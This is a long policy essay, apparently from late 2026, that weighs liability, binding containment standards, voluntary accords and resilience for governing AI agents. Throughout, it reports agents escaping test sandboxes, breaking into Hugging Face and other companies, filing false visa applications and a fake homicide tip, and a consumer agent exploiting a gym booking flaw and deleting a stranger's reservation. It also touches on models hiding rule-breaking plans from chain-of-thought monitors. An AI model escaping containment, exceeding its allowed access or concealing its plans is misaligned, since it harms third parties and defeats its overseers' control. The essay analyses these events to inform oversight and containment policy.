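Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more than officials about the dangers and the cost of avoiding them, because it leads companies to use what they know. Developers do know more about their models and test systems, but this matters little for simple precautions. An official needs no special expertise to require a check that a test network is closed. Each developer also knows mainly about its own failures. An agency that received every developer's reports would eventually know things that no single company did, so good reporting would gradually weaken this argument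 for liability.

Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages it couldn't pay. OpenAI could presumably afford to compensate Hugging Face. A small testing firm might not survive one large judgment, and even a large company might be unable to pay if its agents shut down banks or hospitals, which are Hawley's own examples.

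Compulsory insurance could help. Speakers at a Washington panel in October discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, which makes US nuclear operators carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. But insurers would need incident reports to learn which controls reduce losses before they could charge careful developers less.

The weakest part of the case for liability is that a company may escape being sued. The two organisations that Anthropic first got in touch with had not noticed the break-ins, and Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only when OpenAI came forward. Other victims, such as the German wiki or the volunteer who refused malicious code, may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

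Liability on its own can reward companies for not looking for incidents. Anthropic found its January incident because it kept hundreds of millions of transcripts and searched them. A company that had deleted its transcripts would have had nothing to report and would probably have faced no claim. Kara's recommendations on attribution and data preservation therefore matter as much to victims seeking compensation as to safety researchers.

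Courts spend money only when someone sues, whereas regulators also supervise companies that never harm anyone. This favours liability for the many businesses that use agents, because inspecting them all would be expensive. Supervising the few frontier developers would cost much less, and lawsuits over complicated agent failures would themselves be expensive. METR's inquiry used $400,000 worth of computing and didn't examine whether OpenAI had taken proper care, which a court would have to decide.

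The conditions favour liability when an ordinary business's agent causes traceable harm that the business can pay for, such as deleting a customer's database, but they favour regulation for frontier developers' cyber evaluations, because victims may never discover what happened and the worst losses could exceed the developer's assets.

### The reply, and where the two approaches fit together

Supporters of binding standards object that reports and lawsuits come after the harm. If an agent disabled a hospital's emergency department and patients died, compensation wouldn't bring them back. JB Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen welcomed Hawley's investigation but called it "only a start". In Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, Branch urges Congress to work out which binding safeguards would prevent a worse incident.

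Supporters of liability can answer that the prospect of paying damages changes behaviour in advance, but this works only if the company expects someone to trace the harm to it and expects to be able to pay. Shavell's second and third conditions give reasons to doubt both. When criminals use open-weight models, the attackers may be untraceable, and several people may have modified the model since its developer released it. Containment standards for developers wouldn't stop those criminals either, so the difficulty of tracing harm in these cases doesn't favour either approach.

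The objection is weaker against reporting, because a near-miss report can come before any serious harm. At OpenAI, the warning signs appeared in May and June, weeks before the July attack. But a report helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's own staff had those signs and let the tests continue, so a regulator that could receive reports but not stop a test might have done no better.

Incident reporting and liability are mostly compatible with containment standards. Tsipursky, who wants enforceable limits on what agents may do, also calls for mandatory incident reporting. Hoefer argues that reports would show standards bodies which precautions work and help courts separate foreseeable failures from new ones. A containment standard would give courts a benchmark for reasonable care. Shavell himself favoured using liability and regulation together, and thought that following the rules should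 not automatically protect a company from being sued.

Companies are likely to want that protection, and safe harbours raise a similar conflict. If a safe harbour blocks lawsuits over incidents that companies report, victims lose the chance to be compensated. A narrower version would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them sue on the basis of logs and other records, which would still give companies less reason to hide an incident.

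Political support may determine whether governments adopt incident reporting or containment standards first. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that a supermajority of Congress might back mandatory incident reporting, as well as kill switches. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Wiblin expects a stronger standalone AI bill to struggle to get those votes.

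## The case for voluntary standards

The White House and much of the AI industry would rather have companies set their own standards than have Congress pass a containment law. Supporters of this approach argue that developers know their systems best and can change their practices within weeks. They also argue that a law written now would lock in immature methods, burden small companies most, and might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Some of his officials, however, are considering mandatory incident reporting.

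### Speed, cost and China

OpenAI changed its research environment quickly after the Hugging Face attack. Four weeks after admitting its models' part in the attack, the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes stronger isolation for any run that executes code written by a model. OpenAI had also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed new network controls so that a single break-in wouldn't open a route to the internet. Its staff reviewed the paused research jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart. A government official could have ordered the isolation but could hardly have decided which jobs to restart. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days just to write the minimum requirements.

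OpenAI's earlier practice also shows how a premature rule could do harm. Before July, the company focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. A regulator writing a rule that spring might well have copied the industry leader's practice, and companies would then have spent their money complying with a rule that targeted the wrong risks.

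The same could happen with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. OpenAI now relies heavily on this method, but Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about how well it works, and that in some early research, models did not reveal plans to break rules. If a law required the method, companies could have to keep paying for it after it stopped being useful. This is a good argument against writing monitoring techniques into law, but not against requiring companies to check that a test network is closed.

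OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored, though the share varies a lot between jobs. If a law required the same monitoring, large and small developers might pay a similar share. But much of the cost of audits, secure test environments and compliance staff is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The 20% figure also leaves out the engineering work and lost research time, which OpenAI described as "great cost and delays" without giving an amount. Because the figure covers one precaution at one company, it can't be used as an estimate of what a whole law would cost.

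Some opponents suspect that large developers want costly rules for this reason. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend rules to their own advantage. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincere. But an expensive rule can shut out small rivals even if its backers mean well. The main bills in Congress reduce this danger by exempting small firms.

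One argument for voluntary standards is that mandatory ones could give China time to catch up. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in an October interview that there was "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries from advancing if the United States slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Amodei, who favours slowing down, estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

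According to a report summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai, a single laboratory that paused while its competitors carried on would likewise fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. The report proposes that frontier laboratories in several countries pause together, subject to verification.

The Trump administration has shown little interest in an agreement of that kind. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the rejection of global governance among the themes of a February speech by Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser. Common Dreams quotes him as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In September Trump did agree with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI risks and coordinate on safety. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple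 rogue agent incidents* also quotes Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". China's progress is a real obstacle to slowing down alone, and the administration's refusal to negotiate binding limits helps keep that obstacle in place.

Containing an agent also need not slow AI development much. Pausing training for months could use up much of a six-month lead, but checking a connection before a test or telling a victim about a break-in would use almost none of it. Heavier measures, such as monitoring every run or moving all tests into isolated environments, fall somewhere in between. Supporters of voluntary standards therefore have a much stronger case against a compulsory pause than against most of the precautions in a containment standard.

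### The White House accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and executives from AMD and Palantir came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

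The document is one page long and has no legal force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits". The signatories met officials on December 3 and agreed on the first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

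| Layer | What each company promises | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
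| Outside auditor | To have an independent organisation assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | To receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that someone fixes the problems they find | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The first layer includes a commitment to containment, written as a performance rule. It mentions training and deployment but not testing, where nearly all the known incidents of 2026 happened. An auditor who followed the text strictly might never look at a test environment, though no company would want to rely on that omission in public. None of the four layers requires a company to report an incident to anyone outside it.

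Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single method of testing, though the signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, two companies could pass audits that examined different things. The dates are still an advantage over legislation, because minimum controls will be in place four months after the signing if the companies keep to them.

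The accord doesn't rule out binding rules later. Its signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Supporters accused of opposing all regulation can therefore reasonably reply that companies should try the controls first, and that Congress should require only those that work.

### The task force and the review framework

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they should arrive in February 2027.

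Clayton still sounds like a regulator. He told an interviewer that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). When Anthropic revealed in October that its models had submitted visa applications and a false homicide tip, the task force demanded that all developers disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this a national security duty and not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The task force added that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, and that companies should cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The statement included no penalty, and Congress has passed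 no law requiring these reports, so the task force has none to enforce.

To put the demand into practice, the task force has put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents to officials, Hoefer reports. Kupor has said that officials won't simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work, and has suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while the government remains able to check.

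Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry form a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, but safety and public trust will also require the government's involvement. Clayton's own model is finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked with the industry to develop ways of measuring risk, although both agencies can punish a firm that ignores the result.

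The administration's third instrument is a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Trump ordered it on June 2, and officials showed companies a draft on August 4 but did not plan to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that developers may submit a model up to 30 days before release, and that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing, who said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

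During the review, the government would reportedly hold the model in a high-security environment, log all access in detail and restrict its use even by the developer's staff. This is stricter containment than any of the bills in Congress would require, but it would come late, because officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, when the developer has finished most internal testing. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and within days GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's research environment, was taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. A review of the product could not have shown whether the research environment was secure.

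On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed another voluntary agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts fill a gap in the White House accord. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Google and Meta, which both had test models break into other companies, did not sign either.

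### What companies have done without a law

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company slowed down partly because of the attack and partly because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own safety plan calls "critical". Reuters described the slowdown as unusual for a company that had been vetting new models faster and faster as competition grew.

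The most useful reform may be OpenAI's new rule about alarms. If the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before the rule was introduced, the on-call team let a test continue after an alert. Staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they act. A regulator could copy this rule almost word for word, because it would work whatever the monitor detected.

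OpenAI's reforms after the Hugging Face attack were fast but insufficient. In late September it paused training again because agents had escaped from a secure sandbox the previous weekend (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). A legal standard might have failed too, since OpenAI had every reason to get the repair right and employed people who knew the system. But an outside check before the restart could have given someone else a chance to find the weakness. OpenAI said it would restart only with additional safeguards and might need to "hit pause" again. On September 28 it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

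Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents that embarrassed it, so they show how a company behaves under intense public attention. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint. On November 30 Amodei announced the company would put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its newest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision and Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but investors didn't punish the company for waiting.

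The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated a median effect of two to three days. This may be partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime. Evaluators at METR had also recently estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

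However, Amodei wanted the delay partly to gain time to strengthen security and alignment, and six weeks of engineering could prevent an escape even if the next generation of models arrives almost on schedule. Still, the estimate shows how little one company can slow the field, which is a reason for companies to coordinate or for a government to make them.

Amodei, the executive behind the clearest example of voluntary restraint, doesn't think that voluntary restraint is enough. In the essay that announced the delay, he called for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. He also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

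### Pressure without penalties

Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal told a September hearing the accord was unenforceable because companies could choose to stop being "morally bound". He is right about the accord itself, which has no penalty for leaving, but existing law might apply to a company that lied. Andrew Ferguson, another leader of the task force, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue businesses that deceive consumers. A signatory that advertised an audit it never commissioned might face such a case, but one that openly withdrew from the accord probably would not.

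Defenders reply that pressure has already led companies to make disclosures that no American law clearly required. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents within about two weeks of OpenAI's admission in July. Meta's model had reached the internet because of a mistake by Irregular, the testing company also involved in Anthropic's cases, and had made unauthorised changes to another company's systems. In October Anthropic also told the State Department about the visa applications before the task force demanded immediate disclosure.

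Voluntary disclosure has worked less well where a company expected no one to find out. Google, for example, disclosed Gemini's break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them. Informal pressure needs a journalist, a victim or a rival's confession to start it. Nobody can count the incidents that companies have kept secret, so the disclosed ones can't show what share of all incidents the voluntary system reveals.

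The government sometimes applies formal pressure too. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on the models' security before allowing them back. Every developer that the White House asks to cooperate knows about this. Some apparently voluntary cooperation may therefore depend on powers that the accord doesn't mention and that officials can use without a published standard.

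The unpublished review framework worries people who dislike regulation as much as people who want more of it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents.

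Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and the rest don't know which models it covers or who gets early access to the most powerful ones. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which spares their developers a review, but some of those developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Sacks had warned that large companies would use binding rules to shut out small ones, and small companies now say much the same about a voluntary arrangement. Officials could address much of this complaint while keeping the framework voluntary by publishing it without the details that would help an attacker.

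## The case that containment rules would miss the main danger

Some critics of containment standards think AI agents are very dangerous but don't want lawmakers to start with sandboxes, because they think a rule for keeping agents inside a test environment wouldn't reduce most of the risk. Some of these critics point out that most agents are already online and that criminals can download capable models, so they would rather strengthen the systems that agents might attack. Others expect future models to escape any environment people build for them, so they would limit how capable models may become.

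### Agents that are online by design

Reporting on Anthropic's July disclosure, Semafor put the first camp's argument bluntly, saying that most commercial AI is connected to the internet anyway, "so confinement is irrelevant".

In the UK AI Security Institute's study of agent tools, Stein found that the number of published tools grew from about 5,000 to 177,000 in a year, while downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. About half of all downloads were of general-purpose tools for open environments such as the web, and 95% of those let an agent act as well as read. The number of packages that let an agent make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse. However, 90% of downloads were for software development and other IT work, so most of these agents are probably used by programmers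 and not yet by hospitals or banks.

A small case in Australia shows what can go wrong even when an AI agent hasn't escaped. A man identified only as Andrew asked his agent to book a popular morning gym class. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks by itself. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) cites the Australian broadcaster ABC's account that the agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. When Andrew, who was fourth in the queue for another class, asked whether he could move up, the agent removed the member at the front.

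Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. It apologised and, on Andrew's instructions, wrote to the software's supplier about the flaw. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, nothing suggests that anyone told the member what had happened. Prosecutors would also struggle with the case because the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked for a place in a class.

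The harm was trivial, and the only source is a man who works for a company that sells AI products. It is still an awkward case for containment standards. The agent needed the gym's website to do its job, so any list of approved addresses would have included it. A rule that a person must approve deletions, like the one for the coding agent in the three-tier example, might have saved the member's place. But it is hard to see who would enforce that rule on a hobbyist's home computer, unless OpenClaw came with the control switched on. The booking software's supplier could have prevented the problem for every gym it serves by making the software enforce its own rules.

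### Open-weight models and the reach of national law

Anthropic can retrain Claude or cut off a customer who abuses it, but nobody can do either with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks. Users can also remove any safeguards an open-weight model does have.

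How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared their hacking abilities in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, includes a newer estimate for hacking and an estimate of general capability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the latest figure for general capability, based on how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

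| Who measured it | Ability | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the most capable | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |

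These figures come from different tests, so the two estimates for hacking don't show that the gap has begun to widen. On AISI's own tests, the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then narrowed.

A model months behind the most advanced ones can also do damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, and that the worm changed its strategy as it spread. Because such models run locally, there is no company account to suspend.

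National law has limited reach here. An American containment standard for developers would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi. The EU's AI Act can apply to foreign companies that put models on the European market, but it can't recall copies that people already have. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and declined it. (Mozilla, which makes Firefox, campaigns for open AI.)

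A ban would also have hurt companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Hugging Face used one such model, GLM-5.2, to analyse July's attack after American models had refused, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they use Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60% to 90% less than American ones.

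Those three companies also show that the gap in the law is narrower than it seems, because a legislature can regulate a company within its borders that runs an agent, whoever trained the model. A rule about logins, logs and human approval would work the same way for Kimi as for Claude. But no such rule can bind criminals and hostile states, the users most likely to remove the safeguards.

How much criminals would gain from better models is disputed. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay, argues that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech and that their main obstacle is making money from a break-in, not carrying one out. If so, better hacking tools will increase crime less than people fear. But that obstacle wouldn't stop an attacker who only wants to cause damage. The essay also argues that agents could soon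 make widespread attacks possible.

### Hardening the systems that agents might attack

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announce a new research organisation, STABL, and explain the thinking behind it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, some user will always have a capable model without the safeguards, so the main defence can't be keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands or alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend. The harm then depends on what the model can reach and how well institutions cope. They therefore want a broad set of defences in which resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central.

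The three researchers also criticise many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that capabilities alone will determine what happens to society. Opponents who assume this focus on slowing the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a slowdown can buy valuable time, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

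Resilience is attractive because it works against any attacker. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup and run its emergency department on paper is safer from a criminal using Kimi, a commercial agent acting in error and a test agent that has escaped from a laboratory, and its managers don't need to know which one to expect. Experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) say that established security methods can provide much of this resilience.

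"Resilience" is a vague word, though. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* collected views from more than 50 experts, who couldn't agree on a definition. Backup specialists used it to mean restoring a system after an agent corrupts it, while security teams meant treating each agent as a new kind of user whose identity needs checking. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", a term loose enough to cover almost any spending. One remedy is to measure resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how exposed a country is to AI risks, how well it could cope with harm as it happens, and how well it could adapt afterwards.

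Hardening is also slow and expensive, and the potential victims have to pay for it. A few developers train the most capable models, but millions of organisations run software that an agent might attack. The Firefox result shows how hard it is to keep up, since even after a software maker fixes a flaw, users remain exposed until the update reaches them. Hugging Face had AI-assisted monitoring and still lost credentials and private code. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than its operators can guard against the risks.

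Relying on resilience would still involve an argument about regulation. The company that supplied the gym's booking system had little reason to look for a flaw that cost it nothing, and many small suppliers are in the same position. Getting them to harden their software may take security rules or liability, which would apply to far more businesses than a containment standard for test agents.

### Reports from beyond the frontier developers

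An easier step is to find out what deployed agents are doing. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers based on how much money and computing power they use for training. Matias and Zhang object that these thresholds don't measure what an agent does once someone installs it. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting it works in.

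They would also collect reports from the whole deployment supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see how people use it. In the gym case, that chain includes Andrew, the OpenClaw project, Anthropic, the gym and the supplier of its booking software. The supplier is probably best placed to report, since it could notice the same trick at several gyms, while each user sees only one odd booking. The supplier heard about the flaw only because Andrew had the agent write to it.

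An agency would get more reports than it could handle if every user of a popular agent reported every unwanted booking. Meta's Muse agent system, released in September, quickly passed four million users. Matias and Zhang point out that there are no agreed standards yet for what counts as an AI incident or how to analyse one, and that reports will be unreliable until there are. They want the state to make reporting cheaper and to set strict rules on conflicts of interest. A sensible start would be to require reports only from businesses, and only when an agent has changed or taken something that belongs to somebody else.

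This proposal is compatible with a containment standard. It targets laws that cover only frontier developers, and the US agencies' definition of a control incident already includes agents in everyday use.

### Limiting capability instead

The second camp argues that operators have to close every opening in a test environment because an agent can escape through just one, and that each new model is better at looking for them. OpenAI's agents escaped again in September despite weeks of repairs.

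The most worrying recent evidence comes from AI company employees. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think engineers can fix this, while others want training to stop. These fears don't measure how often containment fails, but they come from some of the few people who have seen the models.

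Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, as the year's test incidents had already shown.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. On September 3 they announced a bill to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Their summary, quoted by WLRN, defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

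The first half of that definition would be very hard to apply. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents do AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The same model could therefore exceed human performance or fall well short of it, depending on the test a regulator picked. The second half is closer to what people fear, but a regulator could not reasonably wait to act until there was proof that a system can overthrow the government.

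OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more flexible proposal on November 30. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

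Their suggested measure is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity over time of its base models, which have had pretraining but no reinforcement learning.

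On December 4 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that capping it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That last objection matters for containment because reinforcement learning can reward an agent for breaking a limit. A cap on perplexity alone could therefore encourage training that makes escapes more likely.

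Critics of perplexity should grant that a company can measure it without giving the model tools or an internet connection. Most other ways of finding out whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold involve letting it attempt the dangerous task. For hacking, that means running a cyber evaluation with the safeguards turned down. If a law used such tests to limit capability, companies would run more of the kind of evaluation that went wrong in 2026, and the law would need a containment standard to make them safe.

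Limits on capability also depend more on other countries than containment does. If American companies stopped at some limit and Chinese developers didn't, an open-weight model could reach the same level in about three months, based on Raschka's figure. It might take longer if Chinese developers learn from American releases, but eventually the limit would restrict only those who had agreed to it. But a country that requires its own companies to isolate their tests protects people from those tests whatever China does.

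### What containment standards can still do

Supporters of containment standards reply that agents in everyday use are numerous but comparatively restrained. A released model normally has its safeguards on, and outsiders have had time to find its weaknesses. Neither is usually true of a model in a cyber evaluation, which may also be more capable than any model available to the public. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, asks whether frontier developers have now crossed a shared capability threshold. If they have, every leading developer's tests carry this danger.

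Kapoor and Narayanan, the best-known advocates of resilience, have moved some way towards this position. In September they admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation in their original 2025 account of AI as a "normal" technology, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how companies govern themselves. They still hold that controls on agents do nothing against malicious users, so they want stronger defences as well. Even people who think resilience matters most, then, do not treat confinement as irrelevant.

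The second reply is that if open-weight models are six or seven months behind in hacking, defenders have that long to find and repair the flaws that a new closed model can exploit. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. The Knight Institute's essay *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* makes a similar argument. It predicts that any attempt to stop the spread of AI will constantly erode, but argues that modest measures, such as testing before release, could give defenders a head start.

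Defenders' real head start may be longer than the published figures, because comparisons with released models leave out the stronger ones that companies have not released. Defenders would lose that head start if someone stole a model's trained parameters, so the security part of a containment standard protects their time as well as the developer's property. But they can use the time only if they know what to repair, and a developer that contains its model perfectly but tells software makers nothing about the flaws it found would waste most of the lead. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the lead is already too short to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users, and reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US and four allies the same way. A lead that short is a good reason to start repairs at once, but it does little to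 justify leaving test agents uncontained in the meantime.

A rule doesn't have to cover every agent to be worth having. Preventing the break-in at Hugging Face would have been worthwhile even if a criminal with an open-weight model had attacked another company the same day. The first camp's objection is still valid as a warning about priorities. If Congress passes only one AI law in the next few years, and that law covers only test environments, it would not address hijacked commercial agents, criminals or badly written booking systems. The law could avoid this gap if it also funded defenders and imposed duties on businesses that deploy agents, but it would then have more opponents.

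The reply to the second camp is less complete. A containment standard written for today's models may not contain future ones, and the reports from inside OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this may already be happening. Isolation, monitoring and drills depend on people being able to build an environment stronger than the agent inside it. A standard therefore needs to require any developer that can't show it can contain a model to stop running it, and not to train a more capable one until it can. Altman and Brockman's proposal contains the same condition, but leaves it to an agreement among competing companies.

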